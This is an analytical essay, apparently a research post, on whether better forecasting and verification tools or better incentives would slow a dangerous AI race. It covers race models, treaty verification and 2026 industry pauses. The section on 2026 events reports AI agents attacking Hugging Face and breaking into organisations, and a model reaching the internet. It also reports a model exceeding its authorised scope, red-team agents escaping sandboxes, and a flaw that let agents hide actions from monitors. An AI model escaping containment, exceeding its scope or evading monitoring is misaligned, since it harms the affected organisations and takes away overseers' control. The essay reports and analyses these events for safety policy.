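The outcome also depends on trust. A company may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither company would abandon on its own) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both an immediate stop and a race to disaster are possible. At this level of trust, faster detection of a rival's stop can at first make things worse, because a company would rather wait to see its rival stop than stop unconditionally.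 Even faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

These results suggest that epistemic tools could help prevent a disaster. For example, a record of how a rival company's leaders reason about risk might help show that they aren't reckless. But a modest improvement in information can do harm where a larger one would do good, and tool builders can't easily tell in advance how much is enough.

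### Information that people hide and promises they can't make

So far, we have taken each side's information as given. In real negotiations, the parties decide what to reveal, and they may lie. Fearon, whom 80,000 Hours cites on avoidable wars, shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how either withholding and misrepresenting information or being unable to make reliable promises can lead rational leaders to fight.

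Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them 10. Each expects 40 from war, so any division that gives each at least 40 is better than fighting. Fearon asks what could prevent them from finding one.

One obstacle is private information that leaders have reasons to misrepresent. Suppose one state wrongly thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. It expects 70 from war and won't settle for less, while the other still wants at least 40, so no division of 100 satisfies both. The other state could say that the odds are even, but its rival has good reason to ignore this because a weak state would also claim to be strong. Khrushchev's missile boast was such a claim, since the Soviet Union was weaker than it pretended.

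The other main obstacle is that states can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose both know that the odds are even today and that one of them will have a 90% chance of winning next year. The rising state would then expect 80 from war and could refuse any settlement that left its rival with more than 20. It would promise now to respect an equal division, but it would gain by breaking that promise next year, and no higher authority could stop it. The declining state gets 40 by fighting today and at most 20 by waiting, so it fights, even though neither side has made a mistake, as with Hume's two farmers.

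Fearon also considers whether wars happen because the parties can't divide what they are fighting over. He finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually offer something else in compensation. He sets aside cases where leaders benefit from war while others suffer the harm, though he thinks they are very important in practice. Company heads are in a similar position when they gain from an early release while the public bears most of the risk. Better information would not change their choice unless it reached people who could penalize them.

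AI companies and governments face both of Fearon's main obstacles. A government may hide how advanced its AI systems are, and a leading country may be unable to credibly promise that it won't use superintelligence to dominate other countries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems could contribute to a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and that the commitment problem contributes more.

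An AI forecaster could reduce the first obstacle by estimating a rival's strength from public evidence. An inspector could learn more, but the rival has to agree to the inspection and may refuse if it benefits from bluffing. Giving both sides perfect forecasts could even make the commitment problem worse by showing the declining state how little it would get next year.

### Known and unknown thresholds

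The danger itself may be uncertain, as well as the rival's strength. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this with laboratory groups that had to cooperate to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. Groups that knew where the threshold lay were almost certain to cooperate to avoid it, and uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when the groups were unsure where the threshold was.

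An invented example shows why. Ten countries must together contribute 100 units to prevent a catastrophe that would cost each of them 50. If nine countries have given 90 in total, the tenth can avoid a loss of 50 by giving 10, so it does. Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. Each country would have to give 15 to be certain of preventing the catastrophe. A country that gives nothing instead saves 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, an expected loss of only 7.5. Every country faces the same choice, so none contributes.

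If scientists narrowed the range to between 90 and 110, the countries would each need to give 11. A country that gave nothing would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points, an expected loss of 27.5, which is more than the 11 it saved, so paying would again be worthwhile. The switch happens when the range is 50 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted such a dividing line, tested it in the laboratory and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it.

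This evidence favours epistemic tools more than anything in the race models does. Better knowledge changed people's choices while their goals and powers stayed the same, by turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. It also suggests that, if the pattern holds for AI, using the tools to narrow estimates of which capability level is dangerous would matter more than using them to refine estimates of how terrible a takeover would be.

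The probability of the harm matters too. In an earlier experiment on climate cooperation, groups that faced a 10% or 50% chance of catastrophe almost always missed their target.

The comparison with AI is limited in several ways. The experimenters could tell players exactly where the threshold was, which nobody can yet do for AI. Uncertainty was especially harmful when players did not know the odds for different thresholds, which is closer to the position of AI developers. Narrowing the range slightly may achieve nothing if it is still too wide for players to cooperate. And a country that withholds money in these games gets no lead over the others, while a developer that keeps racing may win the market.

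An uncertain threshold still produced more cooperation than no threshold, and groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute. Early public promises of restraint might similarly help AI companies, if others believed them.

### What verification could add

Verification could give each developer the two-thirds confidence it needs in the deadly race, but in the mild race it helps only if someone responds to cheating.

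Companies can also respond to violations themselves, without a court. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each company keeps to the safe pace until it finds that the other has exceeded it, and then races. The threat of a race can be enough to deter cheating, but a company may develop a system secretly for some time before deploying it. If a rival sees a cheating company's progress only after six months, and the safe pace is half of racing speed, the cheater gains a lead worth three months of racing before the rival reacts, and keeps it once both are racing.

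How long a delay the agreement can survive depends on the danger. With the same invented profit rates as before, and companies that discount future profits at 25% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Annual rate of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest delay at which a safe pace can last |
|---|---|
| 9% | none |
| 11% | about 8 months |
| 15% | about 4 years |
| above 20% | any |

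Verification therefore matters most when the danger falls within a narrow range. If the danger is lower, companies race even when they can see everything, and if it is much higher, they can keep the agreement with little monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by admitting an "embedded evaluator" who tracks their internal research, and name METR, which tests advanced AI models, as a possible one.

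*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long verification can sustain a pause under a treaty between countries. Its starting scenario has the United States and China stopping frontier development in 2035 and restarting in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind, and about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Because there is less left to copy as the gap closes, the follower would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

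During the pause, however, both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret restart would succeed faster the longer the pause lasts. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. Gan calculates that the agreement can hold only if this time stays above 6.89 months, because below that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the pause.

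| Terms of the pause | How long both countries still gain from keeping it |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | not even at the start |

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by 13 months, which is a useful target for people who build coordination tools. AI systems might halve it by reading inspection records or spotting unusual chip use. But the planned pause lasts 60 months, so none of these improvements would be enough by itself. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Limiting the growth of computing power might do more than better inspection, since that growth limits how long the agreement can last.

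Gan calls the calibration illustrative and assumes what each country would gain or lose, so the exact months mean little, but the direction of the result does not depend on them. The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the military secrets that an inspection might expose. Earlier scholars think the risk of exposing them is a large part of why arms control is rare. An AI inspector that reported a violation and nothing else could reduce that risk as well.

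The pause also holds in this model only because a country can restart its own development in time if the other breaches the agreement. Verification therefore preserves the pause only if the threat of restarting deters a breach, since detecting one would end the pause. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however good verification is, so verification makes a pause possible but doesn't by itself bring one about.

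### Where the power to punish is missing

Companies, unlike countries, have governments above them that can punish them. Suppose a company gains 20 by skipping a required safety test and the fine is 100. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, the expected fine is 10 and the company skips the test. If an AI tool that searches company records raises that rate to three in ten, the expected fine is 30 and the company runs the test. Without a fine, the company skips the test even if the regulator catches every violation.

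Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. Tools that help its officials find violations could therefore change what companies do, if the fines exceed what a company gains by cheating. A developer that expects to win a huge market might treat a fine as a cost of business. Fines also can't deter a breach whose main harm is a catastrophe, because nobody may be left to collect them. They therefore have to apply to earlier violations, such as a skipped test or a concealed training run, and officials would have to discover these in time.

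An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, makes breaches easier to find, but the effect of the findings depends on who can act on them. A regulator with the power to block a release can use them directly, while one that can only publish them must rely on customers, investors or voters to act.

The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. An auditor who finds a breach can inform the company's board, but the board has the same commercial reasons to continue as the managers do. Better auditing would matter if it persuaded outsiders to punish the breach or gave Congress a reason to turn the accord into law.

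Experiments on dangerous thresholds also offer some evidence about voluntary promises. When players knew where the threshold lay, their proposals, pledges and payments matched closely. When they didn't, they pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged. The successful groups kept their pledges without being forced to, because each member could see that breaking a pledge would bring the catastrophe on themselves.

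Some agreements can replace the missing punishment with a reward. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which a lagging competitor gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because a laggard that breaks it stops receiving the discoveries. The leader still has to detect the breach, so verification is useful here even without a court or fines. Verification would help much less in a race where the leader has nothing to offer that the laggard values as much as winning.

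## Would leaders who understood the risk slow down?

People who favour epistemic tools and people who put incentives first disagree most sharply about whether decision makers who see an unsolved safety problem will hold back (the halt assumption). Finnveden's estimate that accurate beliefs would more than halve the risk depends on this assumption, as does Dai's case for explaining obscure problems. If leaders would continue anyway, an accurate forecast of disaster would not change what they do.

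One reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders who understood the risk would slow down, citing the Pentagon's $200 million contract with xAI. The Pentagon announced it in July 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another reader expected leaders under competitive pressure to deploy a system even if someone showed them that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Someone else blamed habit, because companies have rushed releases, let users find the faults and fixed them afterwards since software moved from discs to servers.

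Another objection in the same discussion is that, with the right incentives, people can be amazingly good at not noticing obvious problems. This objection is harder to classify. Leaders like that would lack a true belief, so by the test for epistemic bottlenecks they would seem to need better information. But their incentives would keep that information out, and a forecasting tool does little for people who have a reason not to use it.

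In the year after the essay appeared in November 2025, leading companies had several chances to show how they behave when they learn that something is wrong.

### What made companies stop

The table lists five occasions in 2026 on which OpenAI or Anthropic held something back.

| What had come to light | What the company did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
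| Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| An OpenAI research model had reached the internet in September | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | OpenAI shelved the release it had planned for October | A successor was out by 26 November |
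| Anthropic's security and alignment fell short of the standard it wanted for its next models | Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training | At least six weeks from November |

These cases count against the strongest form of the objection, because both companies gave something up without waiting for a rival or a regulator. OpenAI later said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

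But the sacrifice was probably smaller than it would have been at another time. In August the columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake, though he pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding work back that summer, and a company loses less by stopping when its main rival has stopped too. Both also lead the field, and a company that was behind might have behaved differently. In the laboratory experiment on AI races, falling behind drove the unsafe choices.

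We can't tell how much of OpenAI's response came from knowledge alone, because an incident of this kind also brings public anger and legal exposure. Researchers had been warning about uncontrolled AI agents for years, but in July OpenAI learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

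OpenAI's shelved release comes closest to testing whether information alone can make leaders slow down. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), described a fault that the company had found privately, before the model could harm any customer. An ordinary internal test seems to have been enough to stop a flagship product. However, OpenAI had by then suffered two embarrassing escapes in about ten weeks, and the same result might have mattered less a year earlier. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #196*, noted in late November that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Releasing a successor quickly is not evidence of bad faith, since a developer that has fixed a fault should be free to release the fixed model.

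No forecaster or fact-checker for decision makers was involved in any of this. The closest thing to an epistemic tool was the teams of AI agents that OpenAI used during the September pause to try to break out of its own restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and restarted training on 1 October.

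In this case, AI helped people discover the truth, and the discoveries helped to end the pause. That is what should happen if the repairs were good enough, but outsiders had little way to judge whether they were. OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take some effort may remain. Closing a route also doesn't change whatever led the model to look for one.

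Three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

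### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

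This is the clearest case for the view that incentives matter most. Under the new rule, the same finding about a dangerous model can lead to opposite decisions, depending on how close the nearest rival is. A better test of the model would not remove that dependence, though better knowledge of the rival might change the decision if Anthropic had underestimated its own lead.

Anthropic still slowed down for safety after the change, pausing training environments that summer and delaying pretraining in the autumn. But those delays lasted weeks, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company seems willing to give up part of a lead for safety and unwilling to promise in advance that it will give up all of it.

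### A chief executive changes his mind

In September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives his reasons for wanting a slowdown. He says two things convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

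He also says earlier calls for a pause made little sense to him because researchers would have learned little from studying the models of 2023, which could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

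The epistemic view predicts this kind of change. Amodei already preferred a slower pace in January, and neither his aims nor his company's position had obviously changed since then. But his view of the danger and of the value of extra time had, and he publicly asked for something he had earlier thought pointless.

The rest of the essay fits the rival view just as well. He proposes three steps, and Anthropic committed on its own only to the first, which is to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, some of which would need government support to be legal. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. He presents a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead, and says that pacing does not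 mean halting.

Other leaders mostly agreed with him. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry needed to pace frontier development and that his company would also admit embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the idea too, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of a released model, but it would do much less about an accident inside a company, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

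Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026) that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of governing AI.

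Industry leaders had told the president of the danger and he declined to act, but we don't know what he believes. Accurate beliefs about the risk could change his mind if he thinks it is small, but might not if he accepts that it is large and thinks losing to China would be worse. He did agree to a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and he backed the voluntary White House accord, so he seems to accept precautions that don't slow AI development.

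He also had reason to discount the warning because of who gave it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf can think that the industry shouldn't police itself without doubting Amodei's sincerity. A company that wanted to lock in its lead would issue the same warning as one that was frightened, much as weak and strong states both claim to be strong in Fearon's account of war. Evidence from an independent source would not raise this suspicion. Leaders had plenty of warnings but no agreed way to tell which were sincere, and that is a better argument for epistemic tools than a lack of warnings would be.

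### What followed by December

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible. This is a halt assumption with a very high threshold, since an unsolved problem would not be enough to meet it.

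He also announced the six-week delay to pretraining. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

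A few weeks earlier, METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Six weeks is also about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

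A rule about how companies use their own models shows the effect of competition more directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. He may have several reasons for the difference, since he calls the 14 days an experiment, but it suggests he thinks the right delay is four to six times longer than the one his company will accept alone.

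In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blog Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Only Anthropic's own documents give the original date and the new one, and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. Its share prospectus had already disclosed in October that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month, so the essay presented as leadership a delay that investors had read about as a risk. Meanwhile, the company released new models in September and again ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The blog accepts that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

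Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence of whether investors thought the delay would cost little, because a widely used share index added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. Embedded evaluators could establish whether the company really postponed the work. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, by early December Anthropic had begun working with some, and OpenAI had agreed to allow at least some form of them.

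OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company wants shared standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). It also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies follow comparable standards. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could supply that missing information.

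The thresholds need a common measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts real text, and better models have lower perplexity. A model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

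OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive, and called on others to do the same. If they did, each company could see how far the others had progressed. But scores are comparable only when models are tested on the same text and no developer has trained on it. Later training can also make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

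A shared threshold would also work differently from the ones in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments, where groups cooperated because crossing a known line brought catastrophe on everyone. Companies would set a perplexity threshold themselves, and a company that crossed it alone might only gain an advantage. The threshold would make cheating easier to recognise, but someone would still have to punish it.

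### Why knowing more leads to calls for coordination

Throughout 2026 the best-informed people in the industry became more worried, took short pauses and asked everyone else to slow down with them. A reader of StanislavKrym's post explained this with a comparison like the one Carlsmith's leaders make. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well with the company in the lead and a 60% chance with a rival in the lead, then by its own estimate stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

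Now suppose the company learns that AI is more dangerous than it thought, whoever builds it, so that the chance of a good outcome is 55% if it leads the race and 35% if it stops alone. Stopping alone still lowers the chance by 20 points, because the bad news reduced both numbers equally. But if a joint slowdown would give a 90% chance, its advantage over leading the race has risen from 10 points to 35. A company that reasons this way will respond to evidence of danger by asking for an agreement to slow down together, and it will keep racing until it gets one.

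Evidence would have to be about the 20-point difference to change the company's conduct. A company could easily get that difference wrong, because it has every reason to think well of itself. If two rivals each think the world is 20 points safer with them in the lead, at least one is mistaken. Another reader suspected that Amodei puts the risk under his own leadership at 1% or less. A trustworthy comparison of how companies train, test and contain their models could correct such beliefs. A company that learned it was no safer than its rivals would lose its safety argument for staying in the race, though it might still have a commercial one.

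thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the same belief from another direction. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes its rivals to copy its good practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In thezvi's view, Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so the world gets the acceleration without enough safety in return.

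Beliefs about China also sustain the race, and they may be too pessimistic. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. People commonly infer that if the United States slowed down, China would carry on at the same speed and overtake it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges this inference. It estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the leaders closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models or copying methods American companies have proven.

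On that estimate, about half of China's present position depends on American progress. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to learn from models six months older, and the gap might not shrink. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead, but less than one might expect. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about 0.3 of a step.

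These are one analyst's estimates, and holding models back from release doesn't by itself slow what companies build internally. But if the estimates are roughly right, some American leaders are refusing to slow down because of a false belief about what they would lose, and that part of the bottleneck is epistemic. Forecasters could also build a record on this question, because people can measure the gap between American and Chinese models every few months.

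### How likely leaders think a catastrophe is

The halt assumption is hard to test without knowing what leaders believe. A reader of StanislavKrym's post says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15% to 25%, and gathers that many of his colleagues give similar estimates. Days before the September essay, Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Altman and Brockman run the same company and signed the same proposal, and they agree that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", but they differ about the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

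AI researchers in general typically give a lower figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least 10%. Most respondents don't decide whether to release a model, and they answered well before the events of 2026.

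The evidence about lawmakers is less direct. ControlAI found that many of the British parliamentarians it briefed were surprised by basic facts about how AI systems misbehave, so few of them can have had a considered estimate of the risk beforehand. A survey that asked such people for a probability might mostly record numbers they made up on the spot.

Finnveden hopes that countries would stop racing if all of them put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. If Amodei's reported figure is right, his estimate is in that range and he has not stopped. Finnveden could still be right, because his claim is about countries and requires all of them to share the belief. But Amodei's example would rule out a simpler version of the halt assumption, in which each leader who understands the risk holds back on their own. The beliefs of rivals, and of the government that could bind them all, also matter.

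### What political will might be worth

Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates how much the willingness to hold back could matter. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* describes five plans, each suited to less political will than the one before. He estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A, where there is the most will to act, and 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody in charge devotes any effort to the problem. Under Plan D, the next step up in political will from Plan E, a small team inside an AI company uses a limited amount of computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and to prepare to hand work over to them in a way that is plausibly safe.

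These are one researcher's judgements, and the events of 2026 can't confirm them. The estimates show how much an informed person thinks the risk depends on what decision makers do. If an intervention moved five percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A, the overall risk would fall by 0.05 × (75 − 7), or 3.4 percentage points. The estimates don't cover what kind of intervention could do that. More accurate beliefs might create political will, but so might a frightening accident or an election.

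Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. An epistemic tool that followed his advice would serve the people inside a company who decide how much computing power the safety team gets and whether the next model is ready. Those are also the people whose decisions changed most visibly in 2026.

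## Do epistemic tools improve beliefs and decisions?

An epistemic tool lowers the risk from AI only if its answers are accurate, the people who consult it end up with truer beliefs, those beliefs change a decision, and the new decision makes a catastrophe less likely. Researchers know a good deal about the accuracy of AI tools, something about their effect on beliefs, and much less about their effect on decisions.

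### How AI forecasters compare with people

Forecasting is the easiest epistemic skill to score, because predictions can be checked against what happens. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had predicted such things as the price of oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data. His system beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

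Anyone can enter the cup, and the best human forecasters may not. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters (the Pros) answers the same questions as a team of the best AI systems, or bots. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability the Pros gave it. Zero means that the teams did equally well. A score of −20 is what the bots would get if they gave 49% to an outcome that the Pros had put at 60%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

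| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots have nearly caught up with the Pros, but the comparison is too small to show that the two are equal. Metaculus based its spring result on 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. The choice of bots for a team also matters, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1.

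The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, maintains a separate benchmark called ForecastBench. A program generates some of its questions from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events.

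The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions, and it admits that the estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells human superforecasts and so has a commercial interest in the question, objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 group worked largely alone and rarely updated, although experiments show that teams who discuss a question do better. But the Metaculus comparison doesn't rely on old forecasts, because its Pros make new ones each season, and there too the gap has nearly closed.

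Good Judgment's other objection is more serious. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price. That includes the median superforecaster.

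A system that mostly copies a good market will be accurate where a market exists but may be inaccurate elsewhere. Company leaders will seldom find a market on the possible consequences of releasing a particular model. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system predicted the US central bank's interest-rate decisions only as well as the market did, and it cited market trackers in its explanations. Copying can't fully explain the Metaculus results, because the bots never saw the Pros' forecasts, though they could look for market prices elsewhere.

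AI forecasts can be useful without being more accurate than human ones, because they are much cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. An official who would never commission a $10,000 forecast could request a new AI forecast whenever the facts changed.

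### The questions that matter most for AI risk

Most questions in forecasting contests cover the next few months, and many have yes-or-no answers. Decisions about advanced AI depend on quantities that may grow faster and faster and then suddenly change course. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested about 30 language models on such series, including epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation, and found that the more capable models made worse long-range forecasts.

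Merrill and colleagues compared models' capability with their forecasting accuracy using a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the more capable model always forecast better and −1 if it always forecast worse. For 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, the correlation was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. In simulated epidemics that a public-health measure eventually stopped, it was −0.62. When they replaced the accelerating growth with steady growth but kept the crash, it was 0.61. The more capable models seem to detect a growth curve more readily and then extrapolate it too far.

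Yes-or-no questions hide this failure. In an invented example, an epidemic has 1,000 cases a week, and two models each put a 60% chance on more than 2,000 cases a week by the summer. One model gives a 10% chance of more than 10,000 cases, and the other gives a 10% chance of more than a million. Cases then fall to 500 a week. Both models get the same poor score on the yes-or-no question. A rule that scores their high estimates of 10,000 and a million, by taking a tenth of the overshoot, penalises the first model by 950 and the second by about 100,000, a difference that would matter to a health minister who had used the forecasts to decide how many hospital beds to buy.

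Telling the models what they were forecasting fixed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. Forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues mostly limited the models to minimal reasoning, but the result was stronger among models that reasoned at length. The most capable model they tested scored 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Newer models score higher, so the problem may have eased or worsened since.

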